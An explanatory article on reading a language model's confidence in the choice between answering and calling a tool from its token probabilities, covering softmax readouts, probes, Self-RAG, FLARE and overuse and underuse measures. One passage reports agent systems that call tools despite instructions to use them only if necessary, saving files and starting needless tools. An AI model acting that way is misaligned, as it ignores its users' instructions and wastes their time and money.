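# Token probabilities as confidence in a language model's choice between answering and looking up

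## The choice between answering and looking up, and the probabilities behind it

A large language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to continue the text it is given. Many of these models can also use tools. They can answer a question from what they learned in training, or they can write a request to a search engine, a calculator or another program and answer from the result. A *lookup* is any such request or a question back to the user.

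The model makes this choice by producing text, often a single token (a small unit of text), and it assigns a probability to every token it could have produced. Researchers can use these probabilities to measure the model's confidence in the choice. In *SMART*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) did this and found higher probabilities on correct choices than on incorrect ones. The models may have had some information about the limits of their own knowledge, or they may have learned to respond to wording in the questions that indicated the right choice. These explanations are hard to tell apart, partly because "confidence" can refer to several different numbers.

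### From logits to probabilities

Models read and write text in *tokens*: words, pieces of words, punctuation marks, and a few special symbols that do not occur in ordinary prose. A model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a number, the *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit makes a token more likely, but a logit is not a probability, since it can be negative or well above 1. The *softmax* function turns the whole list of logits into probabilities:

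$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the sum runs over the vocabulary, and $T$ is the *temperature*, a positive number that whoever runs the model can set. The resulting probabilities are all positive and add up to 1.

Suppose a model can choose among only three tokens: a special token that opens a tool call, with logit 5, and the words "Tim" and "Apple", with logits 4 and 2. At temperature $T=1$ their probabilities are 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. With the same model and question, the call token's probability rises to 0.879 at $T=0.5$ and falls to 0.547 at $T=2$. A reported confidence of 0.88 is therefore hard to interpret unless the temperature is also known.

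Only the differences between logits matter, because adding the same constant to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) recorded the logit of the token that opens a tool call in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. It averaged 32.28 on prompts where that token was always the most likely and 25.11 on matched prompts where it never was, so a token can have a logit of 25 without being the most likely. If all the other logits had stayed the same, the gap of 7.17 would have multiplied the odds of a call by $e^{7.17}$, or about 1,300.

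Researchers often report the logarithm of a probability instead. A token with probability 0.705 has a *log-probability* of −0.35, and a token with probability 1 has a log-probability of 0. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026), a paper on training models to make fewer needless calls, defines token-level confidence as the log-probability of the token the model selected, so values closer to zero mean more confidence. The probability of a string of tokens is the product of the probabilities at each step, and logarithms conveniently turn that product into a sum.

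A decoding method turns the probabilities into text. *Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. In the toy case at $T=1$, greedy decoding always opens a tool call and sampling does so about seven times in ten. Greedy output doesn't show how probable the chosen token was, since the text is the same whether its probability was 0.51 or 0.99. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) used both methods in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*. They sampled at a temperature of 0.7 to measure how reliably each model answered without tools, then decoded greedily to record whether it called a tool when it had one.

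### Hidden states and linear probes

A language model computes logits by passing its input through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector of numbers, called a *hidden state*, at every token position. The last layer's hidden state at the end of the prompt determines the logits for the first token of the reply. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that each hidden state in Qwen3-14B has 5,120 entries. The probability of the call token is a single number derived from those entries, so a hidden state may well contain information about a question that this probability does not reflect.

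A *linear probe* is a way to check. Researchers collect the hidden states $h$ that a model produces on many questions and label each question, for instance with 1 if the model needs a tool for it and 0 if not. They then fit a vector of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$\sigma(w^{\top}h + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

comes as close as possible to the labels, and they test the result on questions that played no part in the fitting. Sun and colleagues took the hidden states at the last token of the input, before the model had written anything, fitted their probe on 900 tasks and tested it on 2,250 others. When a probe succeeds, a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries is enough to recover the label. It does not follow that the model itself puts this information to any use. Nor does it follow that the information concerns the model's own abilities, because a probe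 can also pick up visible signs of difficulty such as very long numbers.

### One question through a tool-using model

In an illustration by Qian and colleagues, a person is asked, "Who runs Apple, and what is its newest chip?" The person recalls Tim Cook's role from memory because that fact changes slowly, and searches online for the latest chip because that fact changes fast.

The model's prompt typically opens with instructions about its role, a list of the available tools with their names and arguments, and a template for writing a call, followed by the user's question. In the coding prompts that Gong and colleagues studied, the material before the question was several hundred tokens long. In the longer conversations they took from τ²-Bench, a test of tool-using models, it was 5,385 to 15,690 tokens long and listed 16 to 43 tools.

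When Qwen3 runs without its optional written-out reasoning, the first token of its reply is either a special token reserved for starting a *tool call* or ordinary text that starts a direct answer, such as "Tim" for the Apple question. The *action probability* of a lookup is the probability of the special token at this point.

If the model opens a call, it then writes the name of a tool and its arguments, such as a search tool and the query "newest Apple chip". *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the surrounding system, rather than the model, executes the call and appends the result to the model's context. The model then continues from the longer text and chooses again between another call and an answer. In Qian and colleagues' set-up, software used fixed rules to check each output for either a tool call or a heading that marks the final response, and the loop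 continued until the heading appeared.

The start of a reply does not always contain a single token that shows whether the model will answer or look something up. Most of the models in that study could reason for several lines before writing a block of Python code or a search request. To measure confidence, Qian and colleagues had to train two models to begin every step with an added marker token for reasoning, searching or asking the user.

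Suppose the model skips the search and begins with "Tim". Tim Cook became Apple's chief executive in 2011, so text from the following fifteen years overwhelmingly supports that answer. But Apple (2026) announced in April that John Ternus would take over on September 1, 2026. A model whose training text ends before the announcement can put a very high probability on "Tim Cook" and be wrong, even though the answer to this half of the question rarely changes. The half about the newest chip is ambiguous. Apple introduced the M6 and M5 Ultra chips for its Mac computers on August 25, and the phones it announced on September 9 run on the new A20 Pro. The right answer depends on whether the user means Macs or phones, so the model might do best to ask the user.

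The action probability also depends on the wording of the request and the layout of the prompt, not just on what the model remembers. On coding tasks, Gong and colleagues measured a mean call probability of 0.8486 for neutrally worded requests and 0.0038 for requests with verbs such as "discuss". This difference is partly sensible, because discussing code need not involve running it. The effect of the template for writing calls is harder to justify. When the prompt contained the template but no role instructions or tool descriptions, call probabilities were close to 1 for both kinds of request. The model almost stopped calling tools when the template was removed.

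### What a wrong choice costs

*Overuse* is looking up what the model could have answered unaided. *Learning When Not to Act* gives the example of a model that runs a calculator or a series of Python programs to answer "1+1=?". Each call takes time and often incurs a fee, and Sun and colleagues point out that the fees add up when a system makes dozens of these choices in one session. Qian and colleagues gave 50 grade-school arithmetic problems to XAgent and AgentGPT, two agent systems that wrap OpenAI's GPT models in software for planning and tool use. GPT-4o had already solved all 50 without tools, and the instructions said to use tools only if necessary. Both systems used tools anyway and took about ten times as long as GPT alone. XAgent saved results to files for no evident reason, and AgentGPT started a code-writing tool after it had produced the answer.

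Needless tool calls can also lead to wrong answers. In the same study, two smaller models solved some arithmetic problems without tools but got them wrong with tools. On harder mathematics problems, GPT-4o-mini scored 73% without tools and 54.5% when it could use them as it chose, averaging 2.55 calls per problem. Some of those calls were needed, so the drop doesn't cleanly measure the harm from overuse, but these results show that calling a tool whenever in doubt is not a safe default.

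*Underuse* is the opposite error, answering without a lookup when one was needed. It usually produces a wrong answer from memory. Qian and colleagues also tested questions that, like the one about Apple, join a fast-changing fact to a slow-changing one. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, answered 26% of them correctly without tools and 56% with tools available. GPT-4o went from 47% to 65%. When Sun and colleagues forbade tool use, accuracy averaged over six models was 18.1 percentage points lower on easy tasks and 41.4 points lower on hard ones than under a neutral prompt. Some of the hard tasks concerned invented people and events that no model could have learned about. Since blanket instructions in either direction have large drawbacks, a signal that identified the questions needing a lookup would be useful. Token probabilities are an obvious candidate because the model computes them anyway.

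### Three quantities that share the name "confidence"

The action probability is the probability that the model begins a particular action, given the whole prompt. It is the easiest of the three to obtain, because anyone with access to the logits can read it directly. A probability of 0.9 on the call token means only that the model will open a call in about nine samples out of ten.

A different quantity, $q$, is the probability that the model's answer is right when it doesn't look anything up. $q$ depends on the world as well as the model. For "Who runs Apple?", the $q$ of a model trained on older text dropped to nearly zero on September 1, 2026, although the model hadn't changed. Researchers can estimate $q$ by running the model many times without tools and checking its answers. They can also estimate it from the model's *answer confidence*, a score based on the token probabilities of the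 answer itself. This score can be badly off. For example, the same model might still give the word "Cook" a probability of 0.99.

The third quantity is the probability that the chosen action is right, which is undefined until "right" is defined. Suppose a lookup is right exactly when the unaided answer would be wrong. Then a lookup is right with probability $1-q$ and a direct answer with probability $q$. If a model opens a lookup call with probability 0.9 on a question where $q$ is 0.95, it gives high probability to an action that has only a 0.05 probability of being right.

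Other standards give other results. Suppose a lookup costs $c$ and always returns the truth, and a wrong answer costs $L$. The lookup is then worth making whenever

$$(1-q)\,L > c$$

If $q$ is 0.95 and an error is a hundred times as bad as a search, the left side is five times the right, so the call described earlier as very likely wrong is now the better choice. Real searches sometimes return nothing useful or something false, which changes the comparison again.

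The softmax formula does not tie the first quantity to the other two. Training might, if its examples showed calls where this particular model tends to fail and direct answers where it tends to succeed. Examples written for another model, or for no particular model, could just as well tie the action probability to the wording of the request. Qian and colleagues compared the first quantity with the third. They took the probability of the marker at each step and checked the choice against a label prepared in advance, but did not measure how often the two models would have been right unaided. Sun and colleagues measured two signals separately on one model, Qwen3-4B. They recorded the probability of a call token at the start of the reply, then in a separate question asked the model whether it could solve the task without tools and recorded the probability of "No".

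## How confidence in a choice is read from token probabilities

Sun and colleagues recorded two signals, the probability of a call token and the probability of "No". These are among several ways to get a confidence score from a model's logits. The methods differ in which tokens they compare and which positions in the output they use, and they can give quite different scores from the same logits.

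### One decision token, several numbers

The most direct readout needs one token for each action. If $d_a$ is the token for action $a$ and $x$ is everything in the model's context, the action probability is

$$P(a \mid x) = p(d_a \mid x)$$

with the softmax sum running over the whole vocabulary. The markers that Qian and colleagues added make this easy, but the score then describes the retrained model and not the one they started from.

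Researchers can also restrict the sum to the tokens for the listed actions, or to just two of those tokens. Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens, with logits of 4 for "reason", 3 for "search", 0 for "ask user" and 2 for an unrelated token.

| Token | Logit | All four, $T=1$ | Three actions, $T=1$ | "Reason" against "search", $T=1$ | All four, $T=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reason | 4 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
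| search | 3 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| ask user | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | – | 0.06 |
| unrelated | 2 | 0.09 | – | – | 0.17 |

"Reason" has the highest probability in every column, so greedy decoding would always choose it, but the model's "confidence" in it ranges from 0.47 to 0.73. In their main text, Qian and colleagues say only that they examine the selected tokens' logits. That description fits any of these columns, so their values are comparable with another paper's only if both use the same temperature and set of tokens.

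The choice of readout can change how questions rank by confidence, but not the order of the actions within one prompt. Suppose that on a second question "reason" gets 0.60, "search" 0.15 and unrelated tokens 0.25. Over the whole vocabulary, the model is less confident in "reason" than on the first question (0.60 against 0.66). When only "reason" and "search" are counted, it is more confident (0.80 against 0.73). A researcher who ranks questions by confidence to find likely errors would therefore get a different order from each readout. Changing the temperature can also reorder questions when more than two tokens compete.

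### A call against its best alternative

Most models have a special token that opens a call but no token that stands for answering directly, since an answer can begin with almost any word. Cheng and colleagues therefore compare the tool token with the most probable token of any other kind:

$$P(\text{call}) = \frac{p(\text{tool token})}{p(\text{tool token}) + p(\text{best other token})} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{z_{\text{tool}} - z_{\text{other}}}{T}\right)$$

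Here $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the linear probe. If "search" is the tool token in the example above, $P(\text{call})$ is 0.27. This ratio is useful because 0.5 is the threshold for greedy decoding. Above 0.5, the tool token is the most probable token, so greedy decoding opens a call, and below 0.5 it doesn't. A probability over the whole vocabulary has no such threshold, since a token can be the most probable with less than 0.5, as "reason" was at temperature 2 with 0.47.

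The ratio is misleading when an answer could start in many ways. Suppose the tool token has probability 0.30 and ten possible opening words have 0.07 each. Then $P(\text{call})$ is 0.30/0.37, or 0.81, although a model that samples its output would call the tool only three times in ten. Cheng and colleagues decoded greedily when they recorded calls, so the ratio suited their experiment, but it would be much less suitable for a system that uses sampling.

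*First-token likelihood*, as Sun and colleagues call it, is the plain probability that the reply starts with a tool-call token, which would be 0.30 in this case. It misses calls that come later, such as after the sentence "Let me check that." Counting such sentences as calls wouldn't solve the problem, because when Sun and colleagues told two Llama models to reason before acting, the models announced calls in prose and then made hardly any valid ones.

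### Asking the model whether it can manage alone

For their separate question about managing without tools, Sun and colleagues computed

$$s = \frac{p(\text{"No"})}{p(\text{"Yes"}) + p(\text{"No"})}$$

A higher $s$ favors a lookup. It is roughly an estimate of $1-q$, the chance that the unaided answer would be wrong, whereas the readouts above are probabilities of actions in the task itself. A model could give "No" a probability of 0.9 here and still answer directly when given the actual task.

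Dividing by the combined probability of only two tokens can hide how small that probability is. If "Yes" has 0.02 and "No" has 0.03, then $s$ is 0.6, but other tokens hold 95% of the probability, perhaps including the start of a longer explanation. Spelling can also change the result, because "Yes", "yes" and "Yes" with a space in front are usually different tokens. Suppose "No" has 0.40, "Yes" 0.30 and "yes" 0.20. Counting only the capitalized words gives an $s$ of 0.57, which favors a lookup, but including "yes" lowers it to 0.44, which favors a direct answer. Adding up the probabilities of all the spellings of each option removes this error, and reporting the total for both options shows how much probability is left for other tokens.

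Some tool names take several tokens. The names "search_web" and "search_files" may both begin with the token "search", so a probability of 0.6 on that token is the combined probability of the two tools. If "_web" then has probability 0.5, the probability of the web search is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The first token at which the options differ is usually the most useful for measuring confidence in the choice.

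Software can also restrict the model to a forced format, which sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and scales up the rest. If the format allowed only "search" and "ask user" in the four-token example, the probability of "search" would rise from 0.24 to 0.95, even though neither was the most probable token before. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues forced the tool token on some questions and blocked it on others, depending on a probe's output. The probability of a call is then 1 or 0 and reflects the software's decision.

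### Scores for a whole call

A tool call continues after its opening token with a name and arguments, and these can be wrong as well. Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, compared several scores that cover all of it. Three of them use a single greedy output of $L$ tokens. Write $\ell_i = -\log p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x)$ for the negative log-probability of token $i$ given everything before it. Then

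$$\text{MAX} = \max_i \ell_i, \qquad \text{AVG} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \ell_i, \qquad \text{G-NLL} = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \ell_i$$

Higher values of MAX, AVG and G-NLL (the *sequence likelihood score*) mean less confidence. Changing the sign and undoing the logarithm turns MAX into the probability of the least likely token, AVG into the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and G-NLL into the probability of the exact string.

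Suppose a search request has ten tokens. The opening token has probability 0.9, a quotation mark has 0.5 because the model could use either a double or a single one, and the other eight tokens have 1. The lowest probability is then 0.5, the geometric mean is 0.92, and the probability of the whole string is 0.45. Only the uncertainty in the opening token matters, but none of these three scores equals its probability of 0.9. Without the quotation mark, the lowest probability and the probability of the string would both be 0.9.

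Ye and colleagues found much the same pattern in an incorrect call by Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Almost every token had a probability near 1. Of the few with lower probability, one began a needless argument, "year=1882", which was the mistake, and another chose between two equivalent ways to open a list. They therefore wrote rules that keep only the tokens that decide whether to call, which function to use, which arguments to include and what values to give them. The rules drop punctuation that the format requires. They also drop the later pieces of a function's name, because once the model has begun the name, only one listed function fits. The rules kept 54% of the tokens in calls by Ministral-8B.

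Tokens required by the format also inflate the mean. Across eight models, the average token probability was 0.97 in function calls and 0.71 in answers to ordinary factual questions. The sum has the opposite weakness, because each uncertain token raises it and so longer calls tend to look less certain. Ye and colleagues included the number of tokens as a separate score to check whether length alone could explain their results.

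Entropy-based scores need several outputs for the same prompt. Ye and colleagues drew ten at temperature 1. *Predictive entropy*, as they compute it, is the average of AVG over these samples. *Semantic entropy* first groups samples with the same meaning. If $f_k$ is the share of samples in group $k$, its simplest version is

$$H = -\sum_k f_k \log f_k$$

If seven of ten samples search for "newest Apple chip" and three for "Apple M6", $H$ is 0.61. If all ten make the same request and differ only in their quotation marks, $H$ should be 0, but it will be only if the grouping ignores such differences. Ye and colleagues therefore tried grouping calls by their parsed structure as well as by exact text. Grouping by parsed structure also ignores the order of the arguments.

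All these scores mix the choice to call with the wording of the call. For a call that starts with a special token, the sum splits neatly:

$$\text{G-NLL} = \underbrace{-\log p(\text{opening token})}_{\text{whether to call}} \; \underbrace{- \sum_{i=2}^{L} \log p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x)}_{\text{what to write in the call}}$$

A model that is unsure whether to call but confident in its query can get the same G-NLL as one that is confident it should search but unsure what query to use. Only the first term, which covers the decision to call, is relevant to a study of the choice between answering and looking up. A correct decision not to call also leaves no call to score. Of 240 requests that the supplied function could not solve, Ye and colleagues could therefore keep only those where a model made a call anyway, between 37 and 215 depending on the model. How well the scores identify wrong calls is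 thus a separate question from whether a model was right to call. *Learning When Not to Act*, by contrast, excludes search queries and code from its confidence calculation, so its scores describe the text around the calls.

### Self-RAG and FLARE

Token probabilities were already triggering lookups in 2023. Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-RAG*, trained two versions of Meta's Llama 2 to write special tokens about *retrieval*, which means fetching passages from a collection of documents. One such token can take the values "yes", "no" and "continue", the last of which tells the system to go on using passages it already has. The system fetches passages for the next sentence if

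$$\frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{yes}) + p(\text{no})} > \delta$$

Asai and colleagues set the threshold $\delta$ to 0.2 for most tasks because they wanted frequent retrieval. The system could then look something up even when "no" was more than three times as probable as "yes". On a benchmark that requires citations, they set it to 0, which makes retrieval automatic. Their formula leaves out "continue", although their main text describes normalizing over all the values of the token. If "yes", "no" and "continue" have probabilities of 0.15, 0.15 and 0.70, the formula gives 0.5, which triggers retrieval at a threshold of 0.2, while normalizing over all three values gives 0.15, which is too low to trigger it.

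The probability of "yes" is in effect a prediction of GPT-4's opinion about the request, because the training labels derive from GPT-4's judgments. Asai and colleagues collected about 12,600 judgments from GPT-4 on whether documents from the web would help to produce a better response. They trained another Llama 2 model to imitate these judgments, and it matched GPT-4 on 93.8% of the retrieval labels in a test. That model then labeled the roughly 146,000 examples used to teach the final models when to retrieve. No step checked which questions the final models could answer unaided, so the probability of "yes" may have little to do with whether these much smaller Llama models need to look up the answer.

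The 7-billion-parameter version of Self-RAG correctly answered 54.9% of a set of questions about obscure subjects, compared with 48.7% for a Llama 2 model trained on the same question-and-answer pairs and given retrieved passages at test time. But Self-RAG also judges the passages and ranks its own candidate sentences, so the gain is not evidence for the trigger in particular. A test of the threshold on two datasets gives better evidence about the trigger. Retrieving less often lowered accuracy only a little on claims about public health and more on the questions about obscure subjects.

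*Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced FLARE, a method that needs no training and uses the model's confidence in its answer to decide when to search. The model first drafts its next sentence without searching. If any token in the draft has a probability below a threshold $\theta$, the system searches and the model rewrites the sentence using the results. This applies the MAX score described above to one sentence of the answer. The draft also serves as the search query, after the system removes the low-probability tokens or turns them into questions. Without this step, a draft containing the false statement that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania might retrieve misleading pages.

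The rule treats a low probability as a sign of missing knowledge. It often is, but a token can also have a low probability because the sentence could continue in several equally good ways, in which case the search is unnecessary.

Jiang and colleagues tested FLARE on OpenAI's text-davinci-003 with questions that require two facts from Wikipedia. The model got 28.2% right without retrieval, 39.4% with a single search at the start and 51.0% with FLARE. Most of the gain over a single search seems to come from better queries, because searching before every sentence with the unedited draft as the query reached 48.8%. Accuracy stopped rising once the system searched for about 60% of the sentences, so on this dataset the trigger mainly saved searches. On yes/no questions about everyday knowledge, accuracy fell when the system searched for more than 50% of the sentences, so there the trigger also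 prevented some wrong answers. FLARE brought no significant gains on two other datasets.

Another version, which used instructions and examples in the prompt to encourage the model to write its own search requests, scored 42.4% on the two-fact questions. In this one setting, a threshold on answer confidence worked better than leaving the choice to the model, although the two versions also differed in their queries.

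### What came after

Newer systems are still compared with Self-RAG, for example in *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* (2026), but some other systems handle the decision to look something up differently. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes Corrective RAG, which always retrieves documents, grades each one and searches the web if none is judged correct. *Evolve* (2026) describes a system that commits to retrieval before the model starts writing, then lets it answer in one pass. Neither system uses a drop in the model's token probabilities to trigger retrieval.

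In 2026, Sun and colleagues tested the older idea more directly, using first-token likelihood and the "Yes"/"No" score as triggers. They also tested a linear probe, which did better than both in most settings.

A further route is to train the model so that its ordinary choices need no outside threshold. *Learning When Not to Act* does this with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a question and training favors the attempts with higher rewards. At least two of every sixteen attempts must do without tools. If $R_i$ is the original reward for attempt $i$, $c_i$ its number of calls, $c_{\min}$ the fewest calls in any correct attempt and $d$ the share of attempts that fail, the new reward is

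$$\tilde{R}_i = \left[\,d + (1-d)\,e^{-\beta (c_i - c_{\min})}\right] R_i$$

with $\beta$ setting the strength of the penalty. On a question that the model always gets right, $d$ is 0 and extra calls reduce the reward in full. On one that it nearly always gets wrong they cost almost nothing. Compared with GRPO, a widely used training method, this cut the average number of calls by 18.33% on Qwen2.5-7B and improved average performance by 7.27%. Whereas Self-RAG learned from GPT-4's opinions, the reward here depends on the successes and failures of the model in training. That gives its action probabilities at least a chance of reflecting its own abilities.

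### Which models researchers can study

Jiang and colleagues could run FLARE through OpenAI's API because the API returned token probabilities for text-davinci-003. OpenAI has since restricted this access. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum that ran until March 2026, a user quoted the GPT-5 series error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." Access also depends on the settings used. The user who opened the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* in January 2026 got log-probabilities from GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off, but received an empty list after requiring the output to follow a fixed data format.

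Even when OpenAI returns probabilities, it lists at most twenty alternatives per position, so the probability of a call token ranked lower is unknown. A user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* suspects that the company also hides information about special tokens. If this unconfirmed claim is right, the token that opens a call could be missing from the list even when it is likely. The thread *Get logprobs at output token level* contains a similar refusal from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both companies have released newer models since these reports, so the reports don't establish what is available in late 2026.

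Ye and colleagues say they left out the models at the top of the function-calling leaderboard because most of the companies behind them don't disclose token probabilities, and the openly available ones were too large for their hardware. They used eight models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters, and the largest model Sun and colleagues tested had 70 billion. Anyone who can run *open-weight* models like these can read every logit. So the evidence on action probabilities comes mostly from models that are smaller and weaker than the ones most people use.

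For a closed model, a researcher can still estimate the probability $p$ of a call by running the same prompt $n$ times and counting the calls. The standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, or 0.03 for $p=0.9$ and $n=100$. That is enough to tell a firm choice from a close one, but separating 0.99 from 0.999 would take roughly a thousand runs per question.

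## What makes a choice to answer or look up correct

To find out whether a model is more confident when it chooses correctly, researchers must sort its choices into correct and incorrect, which they do in at least four ways. Some compare the choice with a label that a person or another model gave the question. Some test the model without tools and count a lookup as correct only if the unaided model fails. Others work out which option has the better expected result after subtracting a penalty for looking up. Still others ignore the choice and check only whether the final answer is right. A choice can pass one of these tests and fail another, so the finding that a model is "more confident when correct" means something different under each test.

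### Agreement with a label

Another model can supply the labels, which requires no runs of the model under study. Qian and colleagues got theirs from GPT-4o. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano judges each call during training, and its instructions define a call as necessary only if "a competent model" could not answer correctly without the tool. The model in training may be less competent than that. If it often gets four-digit multiplications wrong, but the judge classifies them as doable by any competent model, it can lose reward for a calculator call it needed.

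Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, labeled 400 multiple-choice questions by type. Half are about facts from news stories of November 17 and 18, 2025, which to their knowledge was after the models' training data ended. The correct choice on these is to search. The other half are about widely known facts, and the model should answer these questions directly. Without a search tool, GPT-5 mini still got 37% of the news questions right. It answered 101 of them and declined the rest. Of its answers, 72% were right, compared with about 25% for blind guessing among four options. Some of the right answers were probably lucky, and the model may have inferred others from the options or from earlier news. A "search" label therefore does not mean that the model would have failed without searching.

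Such labels can also correlate with the wording of the questions. In the same set, 58% of the news questions contained a time cue, such as a year or the word "recent", compared with 1 of the 200 others. A model that searched exactly when a question contained such a cue would match 79% of the labels without assessing whether it could answer correctly on its own.

### The overuse rate

Qian and colleagues also defined a measure that depends on the model's own ability. Let $Q$ be the set of all questions and $P$ the subset that the model can answer correctly without tools. The model's unaided ability is $\alpha = |P|/|Q|$, and $\beta$ is the share of $P$ on which the model uses at least one tool when it has the option. The *overuse rate* is then

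$$O = \alpha \cdot \beta$$

If a model can answer 80 of 100 questions unaided and uses a tool on 40 of those 80, $\alpha$ is 0.8, $\beta$ is 0.5 and $O$ is 0.4. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, Qian and colleagues found a rate above 50% for Llama-3.1-8B.

$O$ is the share of all questions on which the model makes a needless call, so it is useful for estimating waste. $\beta$ is better for comparing how well models choose, because a weak model has few opportunities for overuse. A model that can solve only 20% of the questions unaided can't have an $O$ above 0.2, even if it calls a tool every time. Neither number measures underuse, so a model that never calls a tool gets a perfect score of 0 on both.

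### Ten unaided runs

The definition of $P$ does not specify how often a model must succeed before it "can" answer a question. Cheng and colleagues ran each model ten times on each question without tools, and called a question *tool-unnecessary* for a model only if all ten answers were correct. Otherwise, they called it *tool-necessary*. The same question can therefore be tool-necessary for one model but not for another.

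They applied this rule to four models on 4,000 arithmetic problems and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA. The arithmetic problems ranged from "21 + 59" to chains of more than thirty numbers, and TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common human falsehoods. They then gave the models a calculator or a search tool and recorded whether each model called it. A mismatch occurs when a model calls the tool on a tool-unnecessary question (overuse) or answers a tool-necessary one directly (underuse).

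| Model | Task | Tool-necessary | Overuse | Underuse | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | arithmetic | 14.4% | 38.2% | 3.5% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | TruthfulQA | 26.3% | 13.2% | 17.9% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | arithmetic | 20.9% | 12.0% | 14.5% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | TruthfulQA | 31.3% | 23.1% | 18.7% | 41.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | arithmetic | 40.6% | 8.4% | 30.1% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TruthfulQA | 27.9% | 14.9% | 15.9% | 30.8% |
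| Llama-3.2-3B | arithmetic | 52.1% | 15.0% | 39.0% | 54.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | TruthfulQA | 27.2% | 12.7% | 20.1% | 32.8% |

On arithmetic, mismatch ranges from 26.5% for Qwen3-4B to 54.0% for Llama-3.2-3B. The range on TruthfulQA is narrower, from 30.8% for Llama-3.1-8B to 41.8% for Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-8B mostly overuses the calculator but underuses search, while Qwen3-4B does the opposite, so a general tendency to call tools too often or too rarely can't explain the errors.

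In seven of the eight rows, the mismatch rate is higher than it would be if the model never called a tool, in which case it would equal the share of questions that need one. The exception is Llama-3.1-8B on arithmetic. This doesn't show that the models would do better without tools, since a needless call raises the mismatch rate as much as a missing one. In most cases, the choices were not random. Qwen3-8B called the calculator on 76% of the problems where it needed one and on 45% of the others. But Llama-3.2-3B called it less often on the problems where it needed one (25%) than on the others (31%).

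### How strict the ten-run rule is

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability $q$ on each run, independently. It passes the rule, which requires all ten runs to be correct, with probability $q^{10}$. At $q = 0.9$ this is only 0.35, so a question that the model gets right nine times in ten will usually count as tool-necessary. The model needs a $q$ of about 0.93 to have an even chance of passing. Sun and colleagues used a looser rule, under which a task needs a tool if the model fails when forced to answer without one. With one attempt, a question with $q = 0.9$ would count as tool-necessary only 10% of the time. But a single attempt also makes many labels depend on luck, since a question that the model gets right one time in three will sometimes be labeled as not needing a tool.

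Cheng and colleagues found that the share of problems classed as tool-necessary rose with the number of runs. Averaged over the four models, it was 26.2% with five runs, 32.0% with ten and 34.7% with fifteen on arithmetic, and 22.5%, 28.2% and 31.4% on TruthfulQA. Temperature had less effect. They conclude that their qualitative findings don't depend on the exact settings, which is probably true of the large mismatches.

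The balance between overuse and underuse is more sensitive to how strict the rule is. Underuse minus overuse always equals the share of questions that need a tool minus the share on which the model calls one. A stricter rule raises the first share without changing the second, so it makes any model look more reluctant to call a tool. Qwen3-4B called the calculator on 18.4% of the arithmetic problems. With ten runs, it needed the calculator on 20.9%, so on balance it underused it. With five runs, it needed the calculator on only 13.9%, so on balance it would have overused it, and its reversal between arithmetic and TruthfulQA would disappear. The reversal for Qwen3-8B would remain, but its margin on TruthfulQA would be only about one percentage point.

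A model's ability can also change during training, so a label collected beforehand can go out of date. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) describes a training method that runs the model on each question both with and without tools. Labels based on the model's current attempts can change as it learns.

### Necessity, utility and affordability

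A model may need help with a question and still get none from the tool. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, therefore separate three questions. *Necessity* concerns whether the model can do the task adequately alone, *utility* whether the tool would improve the result, and *affordability* whether the improvement is worth the cost. They ran each model without the tool, with a compulsory call, and with a free choice. If $s^{\text{NT}}(x)$ and $s^{\text{AT}}(x)$ are its scores on task $x$ without the tool and with a compulsory call, on a scale from 0 to 1, the utility of the call is

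$$\Delta(x) = s^{\text{AT}}(x) - s^{\text{NT}}(x)$$

A tool is necessary if the model's score without it, $s^{\text{NT}}(x)$, falls below an acceptable level. The utility of a call can't exceed $1 - s^{\text{NT}}(x)$, so a call can't help a model that already gets a perfect score without the tool, but it can do harm.

Wu and colleagues tested seven models on three tasks with web search and three with a calculator. One search task asked for a paragraph about each of 500 people, places and things mentioned in real chat logs. The score was the share of claims that GPT-4o judged correct after checking the web. The table gives some of the average scores. "Best in hindsight" takes the better of the two outcomes on every question.

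| Model and task | No tool | Always tool | Own choice | Own call rate | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, paragraphs | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 30% | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.5, paragraphs | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 32% | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.5, short factual questions | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 49% | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.5, multiplication | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 66% | 1.00 |
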